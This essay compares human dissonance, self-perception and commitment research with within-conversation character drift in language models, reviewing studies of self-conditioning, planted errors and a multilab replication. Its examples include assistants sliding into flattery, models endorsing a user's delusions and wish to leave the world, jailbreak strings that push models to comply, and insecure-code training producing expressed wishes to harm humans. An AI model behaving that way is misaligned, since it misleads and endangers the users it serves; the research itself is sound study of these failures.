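# Self-perception, dissonance and commitment in people as analogues for character drift in language models

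## Character drift and the analogy with people

Character drift is a change in the personality a language model shows during a single conversation. An assistant that began with measured, practical answers may be gushing or theatrical an hour later, or may agree with claims it would have questioned at the start. Social psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since the 1950s. After a person acts in a certain way, for whatever reason, their attitudes move towards what they did. These findings might help explain drift in models. How far they do depends partly on how a chat model works, because its circumstances differ from a person's in ways that affect almost every comparison.

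### How a chat model produces a reply

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums, and it will then continue a recipe as readily as a quarrel. They turn it into an assistant by writing out the conversation as a labelled script between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's part. They then train it further, reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful lines for the assistant and discouraging harmful ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes both the script format and the further training.

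Both kinds of training adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any given text. In an ordinary conversation, neither what the user types nor what the model writes changes those weights.

Continuity within a conversation therefore has to come from the text. The text a model can read when it produces its next words is its context window, and each message from the user or the model is a turn. When a user sends a tenth message, the chat software passes the model the whole conversation so far, including its nine earlier replies. The model writes its next reply one word or part of a word at a time, adding each piece to the text it uses to produce the next. Anthropic, in its instructions for programmers, describes its interface as stateless by default, so the programmer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* illustrates the same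 practice with a knock-knock joke. The user's latest message is just "Orange", which makes sense only because the request also contains the opening "knock knock" and the assistant's earlier "Who's there?"

So a model's previous replies are part of the material for its next one, and they pile up. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, messages and replies accumulate turn by turn, though a chat application may instead discard the oldest text as new text arrives, in which case a very long conversation can lose its own beginning. This is unlike the position of a person looking back on something they did. Someone who wrote an essay on Monday has, on Tuesday, a memory of writing it, including perhaps the reluctance they felt. A model at its tenth reply has the transcript, word for word, and little else. (Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and programmers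 sometimes have to send that back too.)

### Persona and drift

A persona is the stable pattern of traits, values and manner that a model shows, such as that of a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. In their account, pretraining gives the model a large repertoire of characters resembling the people and fictional figures in its data, and later training selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete this picture is. The comparison makes drift easier to imagine, because a character can change during a story while the author stays the same.

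Suppose a man asks an assistant for help with a speech for his brother's wedding. Its first comments are friendly and useful. It says that the opening works and that the story about the former girlfriend should be cut. He replies that he was rather fond of that story, and the next few comments are warmer. By the tenth turn the assistant is calling each revision "wonderful". By the twentieth, the story is back in the speech, and the assistant is telling him that he has a rare gift and that the guests will remember this night for the rest of their lives. He never asked for flattery, and the model's weights have not changed. If he opened a new conversation with no record of this one, the assistant's comments would be friendly and useful again.

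Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, record more troubling cases. In one, Qwen 3 32B talks with a user who comes to believe that they are developing a new theory of AI sentience. At first the model hedges and denies being aware in the way the user is. Later, after the user has mentioned that relatives are worried, it replies, "You're touching the edges of something real." In another, Llama 3.3 70B begins by saying that its goal is to provide assistance, then claims that it has never interacted with anyone like the user, and ends by endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. A person or a second model played the user in these conversations, and Lu and colleagues studied three openly available models, none of them at the frontier. The cases show that this kind of drift can happen, but not how often it happens to real users.

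Researchers use the phrase "persona drift" for two kinds of change that can run in opposite directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses it for a gradual departure from the personality that the provider gave the model, as happens to the editor of the wedding speech. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for departure from an assigned role. If a model told to play a curt customs officer is polite and accommodating by the fifteenth turn, it has drifted back towards its default. Both are character drift, but they may well have different causes. Li and colleagues (2024) suggested that models lose an assigned role through attention decay, in which the opening instructions have less influence relative to later text as the conversation grows. This explanation doesn't require the model to respond to its own behaviour. If earlier replies simply made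 similar ones more likely, ten curt answers should have helped keep the officer curt.

Some changes in a chatbot's personality are not drift in either sense. One example in Anthropic's *persona vectors* is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a brief period sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. When a change appears across a product for a while, it is more likely to come from training or standing instructions than from any single conversation, so the psychology of how people respond to their own acts has little bearing on it.

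### Three ideas from social psychology

According to cognitive dissonance theory, holding inconsistent thoughts causes discomfort, which motivates a person to change one of them. According to self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, as an observer would. Commitment means that having taken a stand makes a person less likely to depart from it. Psychologists often discuss it with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have granted a small request become more willing to grant a large one.

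Dissonance, self-perception and commitment each suggest an explanation for the assistant's praise of the wedding speech. With dissonance, the assistant may have praised a passage it first criticised, then rated the passage highly to settle the conflict. With self-perception, it may see nine warm replies under its own name and conclude that it admires the speech. With commitment, it may find it hard to call the speech adequate after calling it wonderful. These explanations come easily because they describe the assistant as a person, but a program that continues a script may have no discomfort to relieve, no view of itself to revise and no reputation for consistency to protect.

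A more mundane explanation is that a script in which one speaker has gushed nine times is likely to continue with a tenth gush, whoever wrote the first nine. A shift that comes from the content of the text, regardless of its author, is a context window effect. The influence of a model's own earlier output on its later output is called self-conditioning, and researchers can measure it separately. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's closeness to its usual persona depended most on the latest user message, rather than on how close it had been a turn earlier. They add that each user message was a response to the conversation so far, so the two influences are not fully separate.

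### What the analogy can claim

The claim that a model drifts as people do can mean that its behaviour changes in similar ways, that it changes under similar conditions, or that a similar process causes the change. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others.

A claim about behaviour is only that models and people show the same outward pattern, for example that a model rates something more highly after writing in favour of it, as a person might. Comparing the ratings before and after is enough to establish this. The claim supports few predictions, because many mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Marks and colleagues discuss one such mechanism in attacks that use strings of near-nonsense to make a model open its reply to a harmful request with words such as "Sure, here's". After that opening, the model treats the assistant as a character who is complying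 and continues the reply to match. This kind of consistency doesn't require discomfort or a change of opinion.

A stronger version of the analogy holds that whatever enlarges or shrinks the effect in people should do the same in a model. In the classic example, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), students spent an hour on tedious tasks and were then paid either one dollar or twenty to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who got one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got twenty. On the dissonance account, the students paid twenty dollars had reason enough to say something untrue, so they had less conflict to resolve. This result is useful for testing models because it is the opposite of what most people would expect, which is that a bigger reward changes opinions more. If a model shifted more after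 a weak reason than after a strong one, it would be hard to dismiss the shift as a program repeating itself.

Even so, it would not show how the shift came about. Marks and colleagues argue that predicting what characters say and do requires a model of their beliefs, intentions and desires. A system that had learned to model these well enough might reproduce the effect of the small payment as a novelist would, by portraying a person accurately.

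A claim about process is that the same mechanism produces the change in people and in models. For example, the claim might be that some state in the model has the same effect as discomfort does in people, or that the model infers its character from its replies. Psychologists have found it hard to identify the mechanism even in people. Dissonance and self-perception theory explain much of the same attitude change, and neither had been ruled out nearly two decades after Festinger proposed dissonance theory. Greenwald (1975) compares the theories' predictions for people who have their original attitude clearly in mind. Dissonance theory predicts that they will change more, because they are more aware of the conflict, while self-perception theory predicts that they will change less, because people consult their behaviour only when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous.

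Researchers who study models have some methods that psychologists lack, such as rerunning the same conversation with one thing changed. Lu and colleagues replayed whole conversations with identical user messages while holding part of the model's internal activity within its usual range, and the model gave milder replies in place of the harmful ones. This is evidence about where in the model the drift occurs, but it doesn't show whether the model's own earlier replies triggered the drift.

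The strength of the claim also matters in practice. Remedies that work for people may work for models if drift arises under the same conditions in both, even if the process is not understood. If only the behaviour is alike, there is no reason to expect them to.

### Questions that test it

Researchers can easily test whether the authorship of earlier text affects a model's later behavior. This is awkward to test in people, who generally know what they have and have not said. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant turns need not come from its model, Claude, and can be synthetic. A researcher can therefore show a model the same passage as its own turn, as the user's, or as a quotation from a stranger. If the later shift is equal in every case, it is a context window effect, and theories about how people respond to their own acts add little to the explanation. However, the label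 on a passage may not match its true authorship. A model may go by the label, but it may also recognize its own style. Lu and colleagues cite work by Panickssery and others in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own outputs from those of humans and other models.

People's attitudes change more after an act that seemed freely chosen than after one they were ordered to perform, which psychologists call the choice effect. The nearest equivalent for a model is a difference in prompt wording. One prompt orders an essay on a given side, while another leaves the side open but encourages the same one. Because a model cannot leave the experiment, the experimenter varies only a description of choice, and that description is still in the context window when the model is asked about its attitude. A larger shift after the freer wording would match the human pattern, but the first alternative explanation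 to rule out would be that the wording itself influenced the model's answer.

An external justification is a reason outside the person, such as pay or an order, that accounts for the behaviour. Much drift seems to have one, since users ask, hint and push. A clerk who writes fawning letters because the manager insists on them need not conclude that he admires the recipients. If models behave the same way, an assistant that flattered on explicit instruction should return to plain speech more readily than one that slid into flattery unprompted. Marks and colleagues discuss a roughly similar result from training. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple coding tasks also expressed desires to harm humans, but training on the same code had no such broad effect when the prompts asked for insecure code outright. Marks and colleagues interpret this to mean that writing insecure code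 on request is not evidence of malice. This result involves a change of weights, so we would need a separate test to learn whether anything comparable happens across the turns of a conversation.

Lu and colleagues list slow escalation by the user among the common sources of drift, along with single prompts meant to produce bad behaviour and conversations that go wrong because of their subject. This does not by itself show that small steps lead to large ones, because a conversation that escalates differs from a bare large request in several ways at once. It is longer, it holds more text on the topic and more pressure from the user, and it contains the model's own concessions. Only the concessions correspond to the small request that people first agree to in foot-in-the-door studies. To isolate their effect, an experimenter would need a second conversation of the same length and subject in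 which the model had granted nothing.

Finally, the change in a model does not last into a new conversation that contains none of the old text, because the model's weights are fixed. It is less clear whether the change lasts within a conversation once the subject turns to something ordinary. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, a model that had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker moved back towards its usual persona after a series of practical questions, even though all its answers as the broker were still in the transcript.

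## How a model's earlier output shapes its next output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole reply as the product of these steps:

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_L \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

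Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the reply, and the vertical bar means "given". For a three-token reply, the product is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, times the probability of the third given the prompt and the first two tokens.

A model gives each possible next token a probability, the software draws one, and that token then affects the probabilities of everything that follows. Suppose an assistant editing a wedding speech has written "Your opening is", and the model gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "wonderful" a probability of 0.1. The software will draw "wonderful" in about one conversation out of ten. The speech is no better in that conversation than in the other nine, but the model is now less likely to go on to list faults.

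The same thing happens between turns. The prompt for the second reply contains the first message, the first reply and the second message, so the software draws the second reply from

$$P(\text{reply}_2 \mid \text{message}_1, \text{reply}_1, \text{message}_2)$$

The first reply was an outcome one turn ago and is now a condition. Self-conditioning is whatever difference it makes there.

A language model calculates the probabilities for its next token from the preceding text, regardless of who wrote it. The labels that mark a turn as the user's or the assistant's are also tokens, so they can change the probabilities. But a reply that a researcher inserts under the assistant's label has the same effect as the same words written by the model.

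### Repetition and copying

The simplest kind of self-conditioning is repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) shows that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after the next "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. A single repeated token was enough to start the effect.

*Penalty Decoding* (2023) describes a self-reinforcement effect, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat something the more often the text has already repeated it. When the model is producing the text, each repetition raises the probability of the next one, so the model can get stuck in a loop. The effect is strong when the software always takes the most probable token and weaker when it samples from the model's probabilities.

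*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repetition raises a sentence's probability more when the sentence was more probable to begin with. A model tends to write sentences to which it gives a high probability, so its own phrasing could influence it more than someone else's would. This effect would not require the model to have any notion of a self, though from outside it might look like a person's loyalty to their own words.

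Models also copy the format of their earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) describe noticing this while preparing an experiment. They told models to think step by step before answering, but kept only the answers from earlier turns in the transcript. After a few turns the models stopped reasoning before they answered, although the instruction was still there.

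Newer models also settle on their earlier wording, some much more than others. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions from real users. They then put one of those answers back into the conversation as the assistant's earlier reply and sampled 50 more. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from about 49 different wordings per question to about 8 after the same reply had appeared in five earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 42 to 18, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. One user had asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days. After five copies of one answer to that question, Gemini gave one identical answer in 44 of 50 attempts.

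In ordinary use, copying from its earlier replies can keep a model from doing what the user wants. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 answer 729 turns from 150 real conversations. A second model judged that 104 of the answers, or 14.3 per cent, had wrongly carried something over from an earlier assistant reply. Most often, the answer kept the earlier reply's content or style after the user had asked for something different. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new code kept a setting from the old method.

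### Planted errors in a running sum

Less obviously, errors can also make new errors more likely. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues chose a task that is very easy to do once. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total without showing any working. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

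Even if a model's accuracy on each turn stays constant, its chance of avoiding mistakes falls as a conversation gets longer. If it gets each turn right with probability p, and the turns are independent, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake is pᵗ. With p at 0.99, that chance drops below one half at turn 69. But Sinha and colleagues found that p itself fell as the conversation went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

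The model might have been doing worse because the text was getting longer, or because the text contained its mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the transcript with artificial ones in the same format, and set the proportion that were wrong. When every artificial answer was right, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from length. They could also compare transcripts with different proportions of errors at turn 100, where length was the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

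Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the proportion of planted errors rose. (Sinha and colleagues use "self-conditioning" for the second effect only.)

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell when it did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total. If so, the weakness comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

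They also looked for the pattern outside their artificial task, in records of failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. They estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20 per cent of the failures on one benchmark and 48 per cent on another. These figures depend on judgements made from reading the records, and in realistic tasks it is often debatable which step was the mistake.

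Reasoning models did not show the effect. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before they answer. With this thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding success at the task in training may weaken the models' tendency to simply continue the text. They also suggest that the models may approach each turn more independently because the software removes the thinking from earlier turns. They found no references to the earlier totals in the models' thinking. The models could do the task without these totals, because every word the user had named was still in the transcript and they could add up the numbers again from the start.

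Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not give the same protection. When Sinha and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 models, accuracy still fell as the planted errors increased. The transcripts in that test had to include the earlier working because the models would have stopped reasoning without it. The reasoning models had cleaner transcripts as well as different training, so the comparison doesn't show which protected them. A clean transcript does seem to help by itself, since an ordinary model kept the running sum correct for longer when it was given only its most recent turns.

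### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about reasoning. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, but ran the three proprietary models only on the competition mathematics. Each model first solved a problem with nothing else in the prompt. It was then given the same problem with one or two wrong solutions, and had to check each one, declare it correct or incorrect, and write its own solution.

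Wrong drafts usually lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and by more on some tasks. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 per cent to 18 per cent after one wrong draft. The strongest models lost little. On the 2024 problems, GPT-5 went from 89 to 88 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 fell from 87.5 to 82 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro from 94 to 90. The two sets contained only 10 and 13 problems, so differences of a few points are weak evidence in either direction.

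The drafts also affected how the models went about a problem. Cheng and colleagues studied this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation wherever two branches meet, and two attempts can be compared by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. For the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 − 4) × (7 + 1), which makes 32. Changing one operation gives (8 − 4) × (7 − 1), which is correct. Another correct solution, 8 × 4 − 7 − 1, has a quite different tree. Models that had seen a wrong draft gave solutions whose trees were closer to the draft's than those of the solutions they gave without it, so more than the draft's final answer carried over. A solution with a similar tree can still be correct, so this closeness measures the draft's influence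 rather than the models' failures.

Labelling a draft as wrong did not reliably remove its influence, and neither did the model's own judgement that it was wrong. When the prompt said repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft was incorrect, Nemotron-32B regained much of the accuracy it had lost on the 2024 AIME problems. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 66 per cent with no draft, 44 with an unlabelled draft and 25 with a labelled one. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft, perhaps because it ruled out one of the options. Cheng and colleagues also examined cases in which the model itself had judged the draft to be wrong. In these cases, GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 28.5 per cent on the 2024 problems, while the Nemotron models often did better than they had without a draft.

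Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to anchoring in people, in which information keeps influencing their judgement after they learn it is wrong. Anchoring is quite unlike dissonance or self-perception, because the information can come from anyone.

### Why reasoning helped in one case and not the other

Differences between models cannot easily explain why the two studies disagree, because both tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. In one, planted errors in a running sum made no difference to these models. In the other, a wrong draft in the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 65 to 41 per cent.

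But the tasks differed in several ways. In the running sum, the errors were bare numbers in earlier assistant turns, and a model could ignore them and add up the list again. Cheng and colleagues put worked solutions in the user's message and told the model to examine them. They also chose problems that good models sometimes get wrong, so starting again didn't guarantee a correct answer. And the worked solutions were attempts at the problem the model had to solve, whereas each total in the running sum answered an earlier question.

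The instruction to examine the draft does not fully explain the worse results. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, three of the more robust models still did worse than they had without a draft. Errors in the assistant's own turns also seem to lower accuracy. Nam and colleagues planted errors there in a set of spatial reasoning problems, and accuracy fell for all three of the large models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. In both studies, the planted errors were answers to the same problem the model was asked to solve.

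The results are consistent with the idea that reasoning protects a model when it leads the model to work out the answer afresh, and protects it less when the earlier text is an attempt at the same question. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so this is still a guess. A training experiment gives it some support. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, still below the 52 per cent it had scored without a draft. After the training, the model also made less use of correct drafts.

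A model's reasoning is also text that it has written and must continue, so a mistake can carry over into later steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to continue reasoning that contained a planted error. The model reached the right answer without dealing with the error in 45 per cent of cases, corrected the error in 27 per cent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 per cent.

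### Whether it matters whose text it is

Most of this evidence concerns text that the model did not write. Sinha and colleagues made up the wrong totals, and many of the drafts in Cheng's tests came from other models. These results could be a context window effect, in which errors lead to more errors whoever made them. Cheng and colleagues ran one test with a model's own work. They repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its previous answer and asked it to improve on it, and the model's accuracy gradually declined. But they did not repeat the test with another model's answers, so we can't tell whether authorship played any part.

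Huang and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that long conversations degrade the model's answers whatever they contain. They took 96 of the answers flagged for carrying something over, replaced all the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The second model flagged none of the new answers. But some of the faults might have disappeared on any second attempt, and a false claim can hardly carry over from text that doesn't contain it, so the test is weak evidence about authorship. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text and called it "my earlier replies". The assistant label was apparently enough for the model to treat the text as its own. Even the original replies came from a collection of other people's ChatGPT conversations.

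In a more direct test, Nam and colleagues planted the same wrong answers either as the assistant's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. On the spatial problems, errors labelled as the assistant's reduced accuracy by 37 per cent on average, and those labelled as the user's reduced it by 39 per cent. In coding, the reductions were 36 and 45 per cent. So labelling an error as the assistant's did not give it any extra influence.

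A model's opinions may shift more when the opposite view appears as its own earlier reply than when it appears as the user's. Nam and colleagues asked the same three models to answer yes or no to contested claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their employees. Normally, fewer than 5 per cent of a model's answers went against its usual position. This rose to 18 per cent when the opposite view appeared as the user's, and to 28 per cent when it appeared as the assistant's own earlier reply, although the models had not written those replies.

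This is what one would expect if a model tended to stay consistent with what it had apparently said. However, in this design the assistant's reply can recur over several turns, while the user's suggestion appears only once, and repetition alone makes a difference. In three small open models, one planted mistake reduced average accuracy by 10 to 42 per cent, depending on the model, and five reduced it by 24 to 62 per cent. A fair comparison would repeat the assistant's reply and the user's suggestion the same number of times.

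### From errors to character

Apart from this result on opinions, the experiments with planted text measure mistakes and variety of wording, not warmth, candour or willingness to flatter, which might behave differently. A running total has a correct value, which a reasoning model can work out again without looking at its earlier answers. No calculation can show how warm to be about a wedding speech, so reasoning may offer less protection there. On the other hand, developers deliberately train the assistant's persona, and that training may pull a model back towards it. This may be why the curt customs officer turned polite.

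Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models shifted more in personality over a conversation, and suggest that the drift in their own experiment is towards "a personality that makes errors". A model that reads a page of wrong sums might continue as a careless character would, or it might continue a pattern of wrong numbers with no character involved. Its error rate would be the same in both cases. One test would be to put wrong sums in the conversation and then change the subject. If the model is continuing as a careless character, it should also make mistakes in spelling or dates, which a pattern of wrong totals gives no reason to expect.

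## Cognitive dissonance in people

Cognitive dissonance theory, the best-known explanation of why people's attitudes follow their actions, depends on people feeling uncomfortable. A language model that has produced a run of wrong totals can produce another without any discomfort.

### Festinger's theory

The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed this explanation in 1957. He used the word "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one follows from the other. A man who believes cigarettes are ruining his lungs and knows he smokes twenty a day has two dissonant cognitions, because we would expect a person with that belief not to smoke. The expectation need not come from logic, and it can differ between people and between cultures.

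Festinger compared the discomfort of dissonance to hunger because both push people to act. The stronger the dissonance, the harder people try to reduce it, but they can do so in different ways. A smoker can give up cigarettes, decide that the medical research is unreliable, or remind himself that smoking keeps his weight down. What he does depends on how strongly each cognition resists change, and it is usually easier to doubt a study than to give up nicotine.

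Often the conflict is between an opinion and something the person has already done. Suppose a woman finds a friend's play dull but tells him it was wonderful. She can't unsay it, and she knows she said it. Her opinion of the play is easier to change, especially if it was never firm, so she may come to think that the second act had some merit.

Festinger and Carlsmith treated the amount of dissonance as a function of a ratio:

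$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

Here D is the sum of everything that conflicts with what the person did, and C is the sum of everything that fits with it, including the pressures and rewards that led to it. If the woman's boredom counts for 4 and her wish to be polite counts for 1, the ratio is 4/5. If the friend is also her employer, and that adds 11 to her reasons for praising the play, the ratio falls to 4/16. The theory gives no units for these quantities, so it can only rank situations. Dissonance should be greatest when the reasons for an act were barely sufficient, because with any less reason the woman would not have praised the play and would have had no conflict to resolve.

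### One dollar or twenty

According to Festinger and Carlsmith, Kelman had already found in 1953 that a large reward changed opinions less than a small one. But more people agreed to make the statement when the reward was larger, so the groups he compared may have contained different kinds of people. A better test needed a request that nearly everyone would accept for either reward.

In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, 71 male students at Stanford University each spent half of a tedious hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it again, and the other half turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that the study was really about expectations, and that the assistant who usually praised the tasks to the next student couldn't come that day. Acting somewhat embarrassed, he offered the student one dollar or twenty to take the assistant's place. The "next student"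 was a young woman working for the experimenters. She remarked that a friend had called the experiment boring, and most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.

An interviewer, supposedly from a separate survey, then asked the student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The interviewer did not know what the student had been paid. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not spoken to the woman, −0.05 among those paid twenty dollars, and +1.35 among those paid one dollar.

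Each average comes from only 20 students, and Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 others. Five suspected the real purpose of the payment, three refused the job, two told the woman the truth, and one demanded her telephone number so that he could explain later. Seven of the 11 were in the one-dollar group. A student who won't tell the lie, or who wants to take it back at once, is unlikely to persuade himself that turning pegs is fun. Leaving out more of these students from one group than from the other could have widened the gap between the averages.

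### From pay to choice

The result had other possible explanations. For instance, a student might be suspicious of being paid twenty dollars for a few minutes' conversation. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) describes how later researchers kept the basic method, called induced compliance, but varied how free people were to refuse rather than how much they were paid.

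The usual task became writing a short essay. For example, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write arguments for one. The experimenter either tells them to start or reminds them that they may refuse and waits for them to agree. Students who are told to write have an external justification for what they write, so dissonance theory predicts a choice effect, in which students who agree freely move further towards the position in the essay.

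Researchers also used the method to study the discomfort itself. Zanna and Cooper (1974) gave people a pill and led some of them to expect that it would make them tense. Those people could then blame the pill for any unease they felt about writing against their own view. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment for the idea that people who attribute their discomfort to another cause may not change their attitude. The inconsistency is the same whatever people expect from the pill, so if expecting tension removes the attitude change, inconsistency alone was not producing it. However, the experiment had only ten people in each of its seven conditions.

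Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment, which Vaidis and colleagues later chose to replicate, had ten people per condition. Students who opposed a ban on alcohol at their university wrote in favour of it, either freely or under orders, and a third group wrote against it. Those who freely wrote in favour changed their attitudes more than the other two groups, with an effect size d of 2.40. At that size, the average student in the free group would have shown more attitude change than about 99 per cent of the students in the other groups. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give average effects of 0.81 and 0.51 for this method, and even those are large for social psychology.

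### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues ran the experiment with far more people. A journal approved the design and the planned main analyses before the researchers collected any data. Teams at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants and conducted the study in 14 languages. Several of the laboratories had previously obtained the classic result.

Most teams measured students' attitudes at least a week before the experiment and again right after the essay. Without the earlier measurement, a gap between two groups could mean that one had moved towards the essay's position or that the other had moved away from it.

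Vaidis and colleagues also added a better comparison group. Students who are ordered to write still write something they disagree with, so comparing them with students who chose freely shows the effect of choice but not of inconsistency. In the 1983 experiment, the comparison group without inconsistency defended its own opinion, which might have strengthened that opinion. In the replication, the equivalent group wrote about other policies the university might consider.

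A student read on a computer that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. (Two laboratories used harder exams or classes at six in the morning instead.) The instructions said that the committee had enough arguments against the rise and wanted arguments in favour. The student then called the experimenter over. In the ordered condition, the experimenter told the student to begin. In the free condition, the experimenter explained that taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether the student was willing, and handed over a form to sign. The student then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

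Vaidis and colleagues had 3,822 students for the main comparison. They had excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or would soon leave the university, sessions with interruptions, and one laboratory where too many people refused. In the averages below, higher attitude scores mean more support for the policy, and the pre-essay and change scores come only from students whom the teams measured twice.

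| | Policy essay, free | Policy essay, ordered | Neutral essay, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in attitude | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

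Students in the free condition felt freer to decline than those under orders (d = 0.77), but the two groups ended with almost the same attitude. The effect of choice on final attitude was −0.03 (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.04). Its effect on attitude change since the earlier measurement was 0.017, and the upper end of the interval was 0.11. An effect as large as the meta-analyses reported would have been obvious.

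Students who freely wrote in favour of the policy viewed it more favourably afterwards than those who wrote on other subjects (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). Sleegers says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

The change was small. After writing in favour of the policy, students still averaged 2.6 on a scale where 9 means strong agreement. Students who wrote the neutral essay, which didn't argue for the policy, also moved up about half a point, perhaps because everyone started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to move down. So only about half the change in the other groups can be attributed to what they wrote.

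Vaidis and colleagues' main analysis included students who disobeyed the instructions, for example by arguing against the policy. Earlier researchers, including Festinger and Carlsmith, usually excluded such people. People with strong views are more likely to disobey and less likely to change their minds, so excluding those who disobey makes it easier to find an effect. When Vaidis and colleagues excluded them, the choice effect was still close to zero. Averaging four questions about the policy instead of using one also made no difference, and they found no significant variation between laboratories.

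This changes how to interpret a choice effect in a model. Researchers have reported such an effect in GPT-4o, which would make that model more like the people in the older experiments than the people in the largest experiment.

### Discomfort and attitude change

Vaidis and colleagues asked students how uncomfortable and how conflicted they had felt while writing. Both feelings were stronger in students who wrote against their own view than in those who wrote the neutral essay, and the difference was larger for conflict (d = 0.58) than for discomfort (d = 0.22). Whether students were free to refuse made no detectable difference to either feeling.

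However, among the students who had freely written in favour of the policy, those who reported more discomfort supported it less afterwards. Each extra point on the five-point discomfort scale was associated with about 0.28 points less support, and each extra point of conflict with about 0.32 points less. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, there was no such relationship.

The difference between the two essays grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 after controlling for discomfort, and to 0.63 after controlling for conflict. If discomfort had caused the change, controlling for it should have reduced the difference.

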